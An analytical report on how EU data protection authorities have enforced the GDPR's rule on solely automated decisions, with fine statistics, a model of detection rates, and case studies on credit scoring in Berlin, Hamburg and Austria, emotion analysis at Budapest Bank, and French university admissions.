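# What enforcement of automated-decision rules under data protection law shows about regulators' capacity

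## The rules, the authorities and how to read an enforcement record

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It has applied to companies and public bodies since 25 May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that software makes alone, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. Independent national data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. They receive and investigate complaints about such decisions, and can order changes or impose fines.

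By late 2026 these authorities had more than eight years of practice with a legal rule about machine decisions, and some had applied older national versions before that. Few regulators have as much experience. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also leaves part of its enforcement to national regulators, so the record on the older, simpler rule is useful evidence of how existing regulators would manage with far more capable systems. But that record is hard to interpret. If an authority has issued three decisions on automated lending since 2018, the banks in that country may be careful, or the authority may never have looked for violations.

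### What Article 22 covers

Suppose a woman applies to an online bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank's software combines the answers on her form with a file from a credit bureau, computes a score, compares it with a threshold and displays a refusal within a minute. No employee sees the application. Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, meaning the company or public body that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing.

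Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies only if there is a decision, it is made solely by automated means, and it has one of these effects.

*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a 2022 report by Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, describes a decision as a resolution about a particular person that is formal enough to be distinguished from the steps that prepare or support it. The lender's refusal clearly fits this description. The credit score is a harder case because a separate company may have produced it, but the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a score can itself be the decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

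The word "solely" causes more trouble. In 2017 the national authorities, which then met as the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidelines under which human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Their new joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed those guidelines in May 2018. If a bank employee confirms the day's refusals in one click, the refusals remain solely automated. If the employee reads the payslips, considers factors the score left out and has the authority to overrule it, Article 22 no longer applies. Real cases fall between the two, and Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that some national courts accepted some, often limited, human involvement as enough to take a decision outside the article. They also found courts and authorities examining a company's structure, reporting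 lines and staff training to determine whether a decision was solely automated. Outsiders can't see any of this, and the applicant knows little more than how quickly the refusal arrived.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position, as when an agency refuses a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages before the GDPR's articles, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement. The loan is therefore about as clear a case as the law provides.

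Article 22 mentions profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, but does not require it. Privacy Laws & Business (2025) uses speeding fines to show the difference. A fine based purely on a speed camera's evidence is an automated decision that involves no profiling. If the size of the fine depends on the driver's habits over time, the decision also involves profiling. The refused loan involves both profiling and an automated decision.

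The bank can defend the automated decision by showing that it was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, that EU or national law authorised it, or that she gave explicit consent. A lender will usually rely on the first defence, and the outcome then depends on what counts as "necessary", since a clerk could have assessed an €8,000 loan, only more slowly and at greater cost. If the bank uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, it also needs her explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest laid down in law.

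A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must still offer safeguards, at least a way for the applicant to obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the refusal. (A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.) A bank can therefore break Article 22 by automating a decision without a valid ground, or by having a valid ground but not offering the required safeguards.

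Three further articles concern what she can find out. Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to tell her, without being asked, that it makes automated decisions. Article 13 covers data she supplied, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as the credit bureau's file. Article 15 lets her request the same information. All three entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her. Rijo writes that most people discover such a decision through the right of access under Article 15. If so, detection often begins with someone who suspects an automated decision and asks about it. A bank that doesn't disclose its automated decisions therefore violates Article 13 or 14 and also makes it less likely that anyone will report the violation of Article 22.

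The rest of the GDPR applies to automated systems whether or not they meet the three conditions. Controllers need a lawful ground for using the data and must use them fairly. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe cases in France and Sweden in which live facial recognition at schools proved unlawful under these rules, without any analysis of Article 22. Counting only Article 22 decisions would miss such cases, while counting all GDPR decisions would make them hard to find among those about data leaks and unwanted marketing.

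### An old rule, seldom enforced before 2018

France's data protection law of January 1978 already prohibited judicial, administrative and private decisions that assessed human behaviour through an automated profile of the person. The EU adopted the principle as Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which each member state then had to write into national law. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler report in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2022) that France insisted on its inclusion. There was little enforcement before the GDPR, though Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe a few cases. The French Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that Article 15 did not cover statistical comparisons of a physiotherapist's billing with that of colleagues. A French authority ordered universities to put meaningful human intervention into their admissions procedure. An Italian decision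 of January 2018 imposed a fine of €60,000 on a car-sharing service that calculated personalised rates. Enforcement may have been rare partly because few companies refused customers by machine in the 1990s, but there must be other reasons, since credit scoring was common well before 2018.

### A prohibition, or a right that someone must invoke

Lawyers have read "the right not to be subject to" an automated decision in two ways. It may prohibit such decisions outside the three exceptions, whether or not anyone objects. Or it may give each person a right to refuse such a decision, in which case the right has no effect until the person uses it. Member states had already split on this under the 1995 Directive. Belgium prohibited such decisions, while Sweden gave people a right to opt out.

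The EDPB takes the first view, and so do most scholars. One of their arguments is that the European Parliament's draft of the GDPR spoke of a right to "object" to profiling, which a person would have had to exercise, while the final text of Article 22 does not use that verb. An Austrian court and two Dutch courts also called the article a prohibition, though Thouvenin and colleagues point out that none of the three explained why. They argue that it is a right people must invoke, based on the rule's purpose and its fit with the AI Act, which was still a draft. The Court of Justice has since decided SCHUFA, and even Barczentewicz (2026), a sharp critic of the authorities, accepts in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the ruling endorsed a prohibition in principle.

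The difference matters a great deal to an enforcer. Suppose the online bank automatically refuses 10,000 applicants a year and has no valid exception. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the authority can examine the system on its own initiative and fine the bank, even if no applicant complained or was harmed. Any competent audit would uncover the violation. If Article 22 is a right to be invoked, the bank breaks the law only when someone asks for a human decision and does not get one. If 40 people ask and the bank denies two of them a human decision, the authority has to find those two cases, which are very hard to detect.

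The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. Its version of the article drops the language of a right, says that a decision "may be" solely automated only in the three listed cases, and allows the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. European Digital Rights, a campaign network, objected in a position paper that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). The proposed text still limits automation to three cases, so the change to the contract exception probably matters more in practice. The bank would no longer have to explain why a clerk could not have assessed the loan. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, restored the "right not to be subject" in a compromise draft of May 2026 (Council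 of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). According to Barczentewicz, it also moved the point about contracts into a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding.

EU governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives February 2027 as the likely date for that. The 2016 text remains in force until the institutions agree.

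### The authorities and their powers

Every EU country has at least one data protection authority, and Germany has a federal one alongside those of its states. When a company operates across borders, one authority leads the case and the others comment on its draft decision, under a procedure called the one-stop shop.

Article 58 GDPR gives all of them the same basic powers. An authority can demand information from the bank, audit it, and obtain access to its data, equipment and premises. It can also take steps known collectively as corrective measures. It can warn a controller in advance that a planned system is likely to break the rules. If it finds a violation, it can issue a reprimand, order the bank to make its lending system comply, restrict or ban the processing, or impose a fine.

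Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. The higher one is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, and applies to violations of people's rights, including breaches of Article 22 and of the duties to provide information and access. The limit is therefore €20 million for a bank with a turnover of €50 million and €400 million for a group with a turnover of €10 billion. The lower ceiling is half that, €10 million or 2 per cent, and applies to breaches of more administrative duties, such as keeping records or assessing risks beforehand. Each country decides whether its authority may fine public bodies at all, so the absence of fines against a government system can reflect national law more than an authority's leniency.

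Ranking authorities by euros of fines leaves out the orders they issue. In virtually every case of unlawful automated decision-making that Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna collected, the authority added specific orders, such as to stop the practice or delete the data. For the online bank, an order to switch off its scoring system could cost far more than a modest fine.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. According to Rijo, these articles permit significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless sensitive data are involved. The bank could refuse the same applicant in London without needing any of the three exceptions. If British cases become rarer after that date, the rule change alone may explain the decline.

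### What capacity consists of

Regulator capacity here means the ability to find violations, investigate them, decide soon enough for the decision to be useful, and ensure that the decision stands. It has six parts, and a regulator needs all of them to handle the case of the refused loan.

The EU's data protection authorities have nearly equal legal powers on paper, because the same regulation applies to all of them. Large differences between countries in what authorities achieve must therefore come mostly from something else. One possible source is money and staff, because somebody has to open the applicant's file, write to the bank, read the reply and follow up. Another is technical skill. To test the bank's assurance that an employee reviews each refusal, an investigator may need the system's logs and has to know what to look for in them, such as how long each review lasted and how often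 the employee changed the result. A lawyer working from the bank's written procedures could miss this evidence.

The authority also has to detect possible violations, through complaints, press reports, tips from insiders and its own inspections. Without leads, even an authority with excellent engineers has little to examine. It has to coordinate with authorities abroad if the bank has its main office in one country and applicants in five others, and with the financial supervisor at home, which may already hold the documents it needs. Finally, its decision has to survive appeal. If a court annuls the fine because the authority misread "solely" or made a procedural mistake, the bank can carry on as before, despite years of work by the authority's staff.

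Strength in one part of a regulator's capacity rarely makes up for weakness in another. A bigger budget does not help with a case that nobody reports, and a large number of complaints can leave an authority with less time for its own inspections.

### From violations to published decisions

The enforcement record shows the end of a long process. In simplified form:

decisions seen = violations × share detected × share investigated × share decided

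"Violations" here means unlawful systems, so the online bank counts once, no matter how many applicants it refuses. The two countries below and all their numbers are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful systems | 25 | 2,000 |
| Share detected | 60% | 2% |
| Systems detected | 15 | 40 |
| Share investigated | 80% | 30% |
| Investigations | 12 | 12 |
| Share decided | 50% | 50% |
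| Decisions seen | 6 | 6 |

Both authorities report twelve investigations and six decisions. These figures don't show that the rule works fairly well in Country A while 1,960 unlawful systems operate without intervention in Country B. The number of detected cases is a little more informative, but it suggests that Country B has under three times as many violations as Country A, when it has 80 times as many.

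Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of violations detected, because an authority can count the cases it opens and closes but not the violations it never hears of. If Country B's authority knows its other two shares, 30 and 50 per cent, exactly, then six decisions imply 40 detected systems. But if the detection rate could be anywhere between 1 and 50 per cent, the true number of unlawful systems is between 80 and 4,000.

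Changes over time are no easier to interpret, because the shares affect one another. If Country B doubles its detection rate to 4 per cent but has staff for only twelve investigations, the share investigated drops to 15 per cent and the number of decisions stays at six. If it also hires investigators, the number of decisions doubles to twelve, and a newspaper may wrongly report a surge in violations. Effective enforcement can also shrink the first term, since banks that expect an inspection tend to put their systems in order, so a strong authority may issue few decisions.

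The formula leaves out some losses. Authorities close cases informally when a company changes its practice after a first letter, which may be a good result but produces no decision. They also don't publish everything they decide. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna gathered more than 70 court rulings, enforcement decisions, opinions and guidance documents from before May 2022, and had to work from what was public. Cases also take years, so the decisions of 2026 largely concern systems that companies were running well before then.

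Telling Country A from Country B would require a count of violations that does not depend on complaints. An authority could draw 50 lenders at random from a market of 500 and inspect them all. If ten were breaking the rule, the best estimate for the whole market would be 100 unlawful systems, with a margin of error from roughly 55 to 165. With six decisions, about one violation in seventeen would have ended in a decision, or about one in nine even at the low end of the range.

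## Official statistics: complaints, cases and fines

The authorities together receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). By July 2024, they had also opened more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative and imposed over 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. These totals cover the whole of the GDPR, and most of the cases concern matters unrelated to automated decisions, such as shop cameras, stolen customer files and unwanted marketing calls. The share that concerns Article 22 is small, and nobody seems to have measured it well.

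### Complaints and investigations

An authority must handle every complaint it receives, and the complainant can ask a court to review how it did so. According to the European Commission, several authorities say that this duty takes up too much of their resources, and they regard most of the complaints as trivial or unfounded. This leaves them less time for investigations they start themselves.

The 20,000 own-initiative investigations amount to between 3,000 and 4,000 a year, across some 30 countries and every subject the GDPR covers. If an online bank hides its automated refusals and so attracts no complaints, regulators would have to discover it through one of these investigations.

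The median complaint takes between one and twelve months from receipt to closure, depending on the country. Ireland's median is three months, but the Irish inquiry into TikTok's transfers of personal data to China ran from September 2021 to April 2025. The median mostly reflects ordinary complaints, such as one about a shop that didn't answer an email. Investigating a scoring system is probably more like the TikTok inquiry.

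Few cases end in a fine. In *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025), the privacy campaign group noyb calculated that average from EDPB statistics and took it as a sign of inactivity. PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities* gives some of the national rates for 2018 to 2023. Slovakia had the highest, at 6.84 per cent, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19 and Cyprus at 3.12. But Slovak fines are small, averaging €865 in 2025.

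The fine rate also leaves out everything else an authority can do. In 2022 the German authorities issued 3,261 decisions imposing some corrective measure, compared with 774 in Spain, 332 in Estonia, 17 in the Netherlands and 8 in Czechia. Authorities have also closed more than 20,000 complaints through amicable settlement, in which the company satisfies the complainant and the case ends. This is sensible when a company has merely failed to answer a letter, but it can be a bad result when a lending system itself is unlawful, because the complainant gets an explanation, or even a loan, while the company keeps using the system to refuse other applicants.

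### Fines by country in 2025

The EDPB's *Clarity in action*, its annual report for 2025, lists the fines of 30 countries: the EU's members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The rows add up to 2,161 fines. This is a selection, with averages and shares calculated from the EDPB's figures:

| Country | Fines | Total (€) | Average fine (€) | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | 530,773,000 | 132,693,250 | 45.7% |
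| France | 84 | 486,854,500 | 5,795,887 | 41.9% |
| Germany | 499 | 48,117,083 | 96,427 | 4.1% |
| Spain | 324 | 45,203,465 | 139,517 | 3.9% |
| Italy | 190 | 14,977,860 | 78,831 | 1.3% |
| Netherlands | 4 | 1,205,000 | 301,250 | 0.1% |
| Slovakia | 542 | 468,953 | 865 | 0.04% |
| All 30 countries | 2,161 | 1,160,958,216 | 537,232 | 100% |

Ireland and France account for about 88 per cent of the total value of fines but only 4 per cent of their number, while Slovakia, Germany and Spain account for 8 per cent of the value and 63 per cent of the number. Ranking authorities by the number of fines therefore gives almost the reverse of the order by value.

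Three companies account for most of the total. TikTok's €530 million fine was nearly everything Ireland imposed that year. France fined Google €200 million and €125 million, and the online retailer Shein €150 million. Captain Compliance's *GDPR Fine Enforcement Tracker*, a copy of a public database of fines, lists all three French decisions under a provision of French law on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. If the EDPB's French figure includes them, as its size suggests, about 41 per cent of the money in the European table comes from fines with no basis in the GDPR. The remaining fines, of which there are more than 2,150, total roughly €156 million and average about €72,000.

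The German row follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Two fines on one telecommunications company make up €45 million of the €48 million. The other 497 fines average about €6,300. One of them, a €492,000 fine that the Hamburg authority imposed for automated credit refusals, makes up almost a sixth of their total.

The EDPB's report gives two totals for the year, €1,145,760,374 in the text and €1,160,958,216 under the table, which is the sum of the rows. The difference of €15,197,842 is exactly Poland's figure minus the Czech one, so an earlier version probably had the Czech amount in Poland's row. Denmark's row looks out of date too. It shows two fines totalling €13,300, the amount a district court set for the furniture company ILVA, although according to the same report a higher court raised that fine to about €200,700. These errors hardly change the Europe-wide figures, but they would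 mislead anyone studying Denmark or Poland.

Total fines over several years are just as uneven. In the Commission's 2024 figures, Luxembourg came second after Ireland with €746 million, the amount of a single fine against Amazon that a Luxembourg court set aside in March 2026. Estonia came second from last with €201,000, though its authority had taken those 332 corrective measures in 2022 alone. In 2025 the Estonian authority fined a pharmaceutical wholesaler €3 million, about fifteen times the Commission's total for Estonia.

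Differences in the number of fines have several possible causes. In *Numbers and Figures* (2026), the law firm CMS mentions staff numbers and regulatory approach; the Swedish authority, for example, tends to try advice, reprimands and warnings before issuing fines. CMS also notes that Spain's authority has issued more than 80 fines against a single telecommunications provider. Another authority might have combined some of those cases into one large investigation and reported one fine.

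### Counting the fines for automated decisions

Neither the Commission's totals nor the EDPB's table separates fines by article. CMS's GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the usual source for that detail, held 3,062 fines on 1 March 2026. CMS sorts them into nine types of violation, such as an insufficient legal basis or weak security, but none is automated decision-making, so any count of fines for it has to rely on the articles quoted in each entry.

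In Captain Compliance's copy of the table, which runs to October 2025, one of the 117 newest entries lists Article 22 among the quoted articles. It is a Czech fine of €200 from 2021 against a self-employed person. Eight entries list the articles as "Unknown".

One in 117 would correspond to 26 fines in the whole database. Even if the 117 were a random sample, the plausible range would be one to about 140 fines. They are far from random, because 48 of them are older Czech fines that CMS added as a batch. The eight fines whose articles are unknown are a bigger problem. If the same share of the whole database lacks this information, any search by article would miss about 200 fines, which is probably more than all the fines that do cite Article 22.

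One of those unknowns is the €492,000 Hamburg fine. The EDPB files it under the title "Violations concerning automated decisions in individual cases" and names Article 22. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker describes the same automated refusals but lists the articles as "Unknown" and the type as non-compliance with general principles. Searching the tracker for Article 22 would miss this fine but find a smaller one from a similar Berlin case, the €300,000 fine from 2023 in the *Deutsche Kreditbank* entry.

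The Berlin entry cites three provisions: the general duty of fairness and transparency, the right of access and the safeguards in Article 22(3). It does not divide the fine between the automated decision and the refusal to explain it. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Analytics* page, a fine that cites several articles counts once for each, so the Czech fine of €200 would count seven times in a breakdown by article.

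The Tracker also lacks most fines. *GDPR breaches led to over €1B in fines in 2025* (2026), an analysis of the Tracker on 5 January 2026 by the software company Surfshark, found just over 330 fines for 2025, worth nearly €1.15 billion. The EDPB's table lists 2,161 fines for the same year, worth almost the same amount. The Tracker thus had about 15 per cent of the fines and nearly all of the money, even though it also includes British fines, which the EDPB leaves out. This coverage is excellent for studying the largest fines but poor for studying Article 22, because a first fine against a small lender or landlord could easily be among the missing 85 per cent.

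The gap is especially wide in Germany. The Tracker's Hamburg entry ranks that fine among 117 German fines since 2018, while the EDPB counts 499 in 2025 alone. MLex's *Hesse data watchdog issued 113 fines in 2022* (2023) reports that this one German state's fines for the year totalled €44,350, or about €390 each. The obvious reason for the gap is that authorities do not publish every fine. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) explains that publishing a decision can count as a separate sanction under some national laws, so authorities there may publish little. Surfshark cites a 2025 study in which Baquero and colleagues rated 23 authorities on how fully they disclose their fines, with Germany, Slovakia and Austria at the bottom. Those three countries issued 1,099 fines in 2025, just over half of the European total, according to the EDPB's table. Surfshark also wrote that Slovenia's authority had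 never imposed a fine, while the EDPB lists 80 from Slovenia in 2025.

Even a complete list of fines would omit decisions that imposed none. For example, datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a case about the credit bureau KSV1870 in which the Austrian authority prohibited an unlawful scoring practice. GDPRhub, a public wiki that collects decisions of authorities and courts, is a better place to look for such cases, though its editors can only include the decisions they obtain.

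Many cases about profiling also end without a finding on Article 22. Hungary's authority fined a bank more than €650,000 for using software that analysed emotions in recorded customer calls, and ordered the bank to change the system within 60 days. The authority did not assess the system under Article 22, because the software made no direct decision and only gave employees a basis for further steps.

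Employment cases follow a similar pattern. Gaudio and Nogarede studied ten countries in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (2025), written for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. They found that most decisions rested on the GDPR's general principles, the need for a lawful ground, and the rights to information and access. Far fewer involved Article 22, and most of those concerned platform companies. The Italian authority fined the food-delivery firms Glovo and Deliveroo. In the Netherlands, drivers for Uber and Ola took similar issues to court, so those cases led to judgments rather than fines.

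Counting enforcement decisions by article can work for a more familiar right, the right to have personal data erased (Article 17). *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports 4,206 decisions in the GDPR's first five years, of which 205, or close to 5 per cent, cite that article. There appears to be no equivalent count for Article 22. The closest is the collection by Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, but its 70-odd items include court rulings and guidance, so fines can only be a fraction of them.

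The Commission's figure of 6,680 fines and the EDPB's figure of 2,161 for 2025 add up to more than 8,800, excluding fines from late 2024. Probably only dozens of these, or less than 1 per cent, rest on Article 22. This is a rough estimate based on publicly known cases, and unpublished German or Slovak fines could prove it wrong.

### One fine in August 2026

The total value of these fines is even less stable than their number. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million, mainly for deactivating drivers' accounts without meaningful human intervention, according to VinciWorks' *A computer cut off their income*. The Berlin and Hamburg fines together come to €792,000, about a thousandth of the Uber fine.

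The Uber fine added only one to the number of fines under Article 22, but it greatly increased their total value. The total before August 2026 is uncertain, especially as it should include the Italian platform fines, but its exact size hardly matters. If it was €20 million, the Uber fine raised it to €845 million, or 42 times as much. If it was €50 million, it still grew more than seventeenfold.

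A single large fine also distorts the average. The Czech, Berlin and Hamburg fines have a mean of about €264,000 and a median of €300,000. Adding the Uber fine raises the mean to about €206 million, but the median to only €396,000. Four cases are too few to describe European enforcement, but a chart of fines by year would show a huge rise in 2026, almost all of it from one authority's decision about conduct between 2018 and 2022.

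A single large fine or court ruling can noticeably change even the total for the whole GDPR. In late June 2026 the GDPR Enforcement Tracker listed 3,195 entries totalling €6.31 billion, and the Uber fine alone adds 13 per cent to that. The Tracker's total grew by only €487.6 million between the 2025 and 2026 editions of CMS's report, although the fines on TikTok, Google and Shein together exceeded €1 billion, presumably because CMS had removed the Amazon fine after a court annulled it.

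### What the totals say about capacity

The Dutch authority had looked weak in the official figures. It took 17 corrective measures in 2022 and issued four fines worth €1.2 million in 2025, fewer than Latvia. During at least part of that time it was presumably working on the Uber case, which added nothing to the statistics until August 2026. An authority with a low annual total may be doing very little, or it may have put its best people on a single difficult investigation.

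Large fines are better evidence, because they show that an authority can investigate a company with far more money and lawyers than it has, and reach a decision. Ireland has done this repeatedly. On 1 March 2026, before the Dutch fine of almost €825 million, it accounted for nine of the ten largest fines in the Tracker. It also gets the opportunity more often than others, because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. The 542 Slovak fines are evidence that the Slovak authority can process many small cases, but not that it could analyse a bank's scoring model.

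The totals are least informative about how well authorities detect violations. More than 100,000 complaints a year show that people know the authorities exist and are willing to write to them, but they don't show how many systems go unreported.

Authorities could improve their statistics without new investigations by publishing, for each decision, the articles they applied, whether a complaint started the case, when they opened the file and what remained of the decision after any appeal. Researchers could then at least compare how long Article 22 cases take and how often an authority finds them itself. Current practice falls far short of this. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung study covered ten countries, and for most of them it found no systematic figures on how many complaints about workplace data the authorities had received.

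## National decisions on credit scoring and government systems

Individual case files record who complained, what the authority examined and what it objected to, none of which appears in the official totals. Eight decisions from five countries cover lending and public administration, two areas where disputes about automated decisions are common.

### Refused credit cards in Berlin and Hamburg

A man with a good credit score and a high regular income applied online for a credit card from Deutsche Kreditbank. The form asked about his income, occupation and personal details. The bank's software added data from outside sources, applied criteria the bank had set in advance and rejected him without giving a specific reason. When the bank refused his request for an explanation, he complained to Berlin's data protection authority. The fullest description of the application process is in *German Federal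 Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP). The title wrongly attributes the fine to the federal authority; the Berlin state authority imposed it.

The EDPB lists the €300,000 fine under 31 May 2023. The Berlin authority based the amount partly on the bank's high turnover and on its having deliberately designed its application process and its handling of information requests this way. The authority did not name the bank, and IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* calls it "unnamed". The name comes from the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The bank has paid the fine, which is final, as dpa reported in *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024). The fine made up more than half of the €549,410 in fines that the Berlin authority imposed in 2023.

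The Hamburg case of September 2025 was very similar. A financial company used software that rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and it did not give them adequate reasons when they asked. The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) explained in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had reduced the fine considerably, to €492,000, because the company cooperated and worked hard to improve how it handled such requests. The company accepted the fine, which was almost two thirds of the roughly €775,000 in fines the authority had imposed so far that year. Most of the authority's other cases were simpler, and six involved employees of the police and other public bodies who had looked up private individuals in official databases.

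Both authorities penalised companies for failing to explain automated refusals. In both cases the software had rejected people with good credit, which suggests a mistake in the data or the criteria. The public accounts do not describe the mistake or whether either company corrected it. A lender in this position can comply by explaining its refusals better. An applicant who learns that a recent change of address counted against her can at least dispute the point, but the lender will still refuse the next applicant who has just moved.

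### One customer's credit score in Austria

The Austrian authority went further in a decision on KSV1870, a credit bureau that supplies companies with a score called the RiskIndicator. On 17 October 2023 a man tried, through an agency, to sign up with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute the supplier sent him a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds. His score was 403, according to his complaint, and a later letter from the supplier suggests its system refused anyone with 400 or more. When he protested, KSV1870 checked the score by hand and lowered it, which improved his rating.

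The man asked both companies how they had reached this result, and in August 2024 he complained with noyb's help. The authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), decided the case on 25 September 2025, almost 13 months after the complaint and 23 months after the refusal. It relied on the companies' written statements, their privacy notices and the timing of the emails. The supplier had admitted that the process was automatic, and the authority added that nobody could check an application, query a database, decide and write a message in one minute. It therefore did not need to inspect any software to establish the facts, and the decision mentions no inspection.

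KSV1870 argued that it only provided a number and that the supplier made the decision. The authority rejected this defence because, under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can itself be the decision. The bureau had no contract with the man, no consent from him and no law that authorised its practice, so it had violated Article 22. The Court of Justice issued SCHUFA seven weeks after the refusal, but the authority applied it because the Court's interpretations normally cover earlier events too.

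The authority was just as strict about the explanation. KSV1870 had told the man that each variable could have a positive, negative or neutral effect on his score. The Datenschutzbehörde called this trivial because no other effect is conceivable. Although KSV1870 regarded its exact method as a trade secret, the authority gave it four weeks to explain which data went into the score, what mathematical and statistical principles it used and how each item influenced the result. The industry had some warning, because the Datenschutzbehörde had written to the trade body for financial service providers in March 2025 about the right to an explanation of credit scores.

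The energy supplier's refusal was also an automated decision, and the supplier had broken its duties to provide information. But the authority accepted that the automation was necessary for entering into contracts. The supplier receives between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. At 30 minutes each, checking 6,000 manually would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees, which the authority considered unreasonable.

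This calculation favours the supplier because it assumes that an employee checks every application, although only the refusals harm anyone. If the system refused one applicant in ten, employees could review all 600 refusals in 300 hours a month, about two people's work. The argument also favours large companies, since any firm with enough applicants can show that manual checks would be expensive. The Austrian authority's position was thus close to the contract exception that the Commission proposed two months later in the Digital Omnibus.

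The authority was also satisfied with the supplier's safeguards. After the man objected, the supplier reviewed his case and in January 2024, almost three months after the refusal, offered him a different, less favourable tariff. By then he had signed a worse contract with a competitor.

The ban on KSV1870 covers only one man's data, and only scores that companies use for automated decisions without his consent. The order does not stop KSV1870 from scoring other people, though it would be unwise to ignore the reasoning in their cases. An appeal normally suspends such a decision, and noyb (2025) expected the companies to appeal.

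With bans of this kind, each new complaint protects only one more person. noyb has tried to get around this limit in its dispute with CRIF, another large Austrian credit bureau. According to datenschutz notizen, it coordinated access requests from 2,440 people and evaluated more than 40,000 records of queries about them. It launched a class action in June 2026. In *Secret scoring* (2026), noyb alleges that CRIF bases its scores for 90 per cent of the people affected mainly on address, gender and age. noyb is a party to the dispute, so its figures need checking, but they draw on far more people than a single complaint can.

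### Emotion analysis at Budapest Bank

While dealing with another matter, Hungary's authority noticed that Budapest Bank was using software to analyse customer service calls automatically without clearly telling customers. It opened an investigation on its own initiative, in September 2021 according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The authority reached its decision about five months later, on 8 February 2022, although it had to examine more than three years of the bank's conduct.

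The EDPB published the Hungarian authority's summary as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Every night the software went through the new recordings, picked out keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to call back. The bank stored the results for 45 days. It also used them to rate its call-centre staff, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*.

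The authority relied on the GDPR's general rules instead of Article 22. The bank had no lawful ground for the analysis, did not inform callers about it and gave them no way to object. The bank had classed the system as high-risk in its own impact assessment but proposed no measure that reduced the risk. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and to continue the rest only if it made the system comply with the GDPR. No authority has published an order that protects all of a company's customers in any of the other three financial cases.

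The fine was 250 million forints, which the authority converted to about €650,000. CMS put it at €675,675 and Lewis Silkin at roughly €700,000, presumably using different exchange rates. It was the authority's highest fine at the time, according to DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022). Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court later upheld the decision.

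German authorities have also dealt with profiling by banks under the general rules. LfD Niedersachsen's *Bußgelder in Höhe von 705.000 Euro nach DSGVO in Niedersachsen* (2026) includes 2025 fines against banks in Lower Saxony that built advertising profiles of their customers, which meant using the data for a new purpose without a lawful ground.

### University admissions in France

School leavers in France used to apply for higher education through a platform called Admission Post-Bac (APB), on which they could list up to 24 choices. Selective programmes could consider grades and interviews. For non-selective programmes, an algorithm ranked candidates by the education district they lived in, how high they had listed the programme and their family situation, and broke ties at random. A second algorithm then sent out the offers, and universities could not change the result.

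The French authority, the CNIL, had known about the platform since at least March 2011, when it gave an opinion on the draft of the decree that formally established it. But it investigated only after a complaint of 25 November 2016. In March 2017, a team spent two days at the institute in Toulouse that ran the system. The authority's president issued a formal notice on 30 August 2017, nine months after the complaint (*Décision n°2017-053 du 30 août 2017*, 2017).

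The CNIL found that the ministry of higher education was making decisions with legal effects by algorithm alone, which French law already prohibited before the GDPR. When candidates contested their placement, the ministry told them that there were too many applicants for too few places, without mentioning an algorithm, and nobody looked at their case again. The CNIL also objected to missing information on the application form and to a contract without clauses on data security. It gave the ministry three months to fix these problems and to involve a person who could take candidates' comments into account. The notice is addressed to the ministry, although Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe it as an order to the universities.

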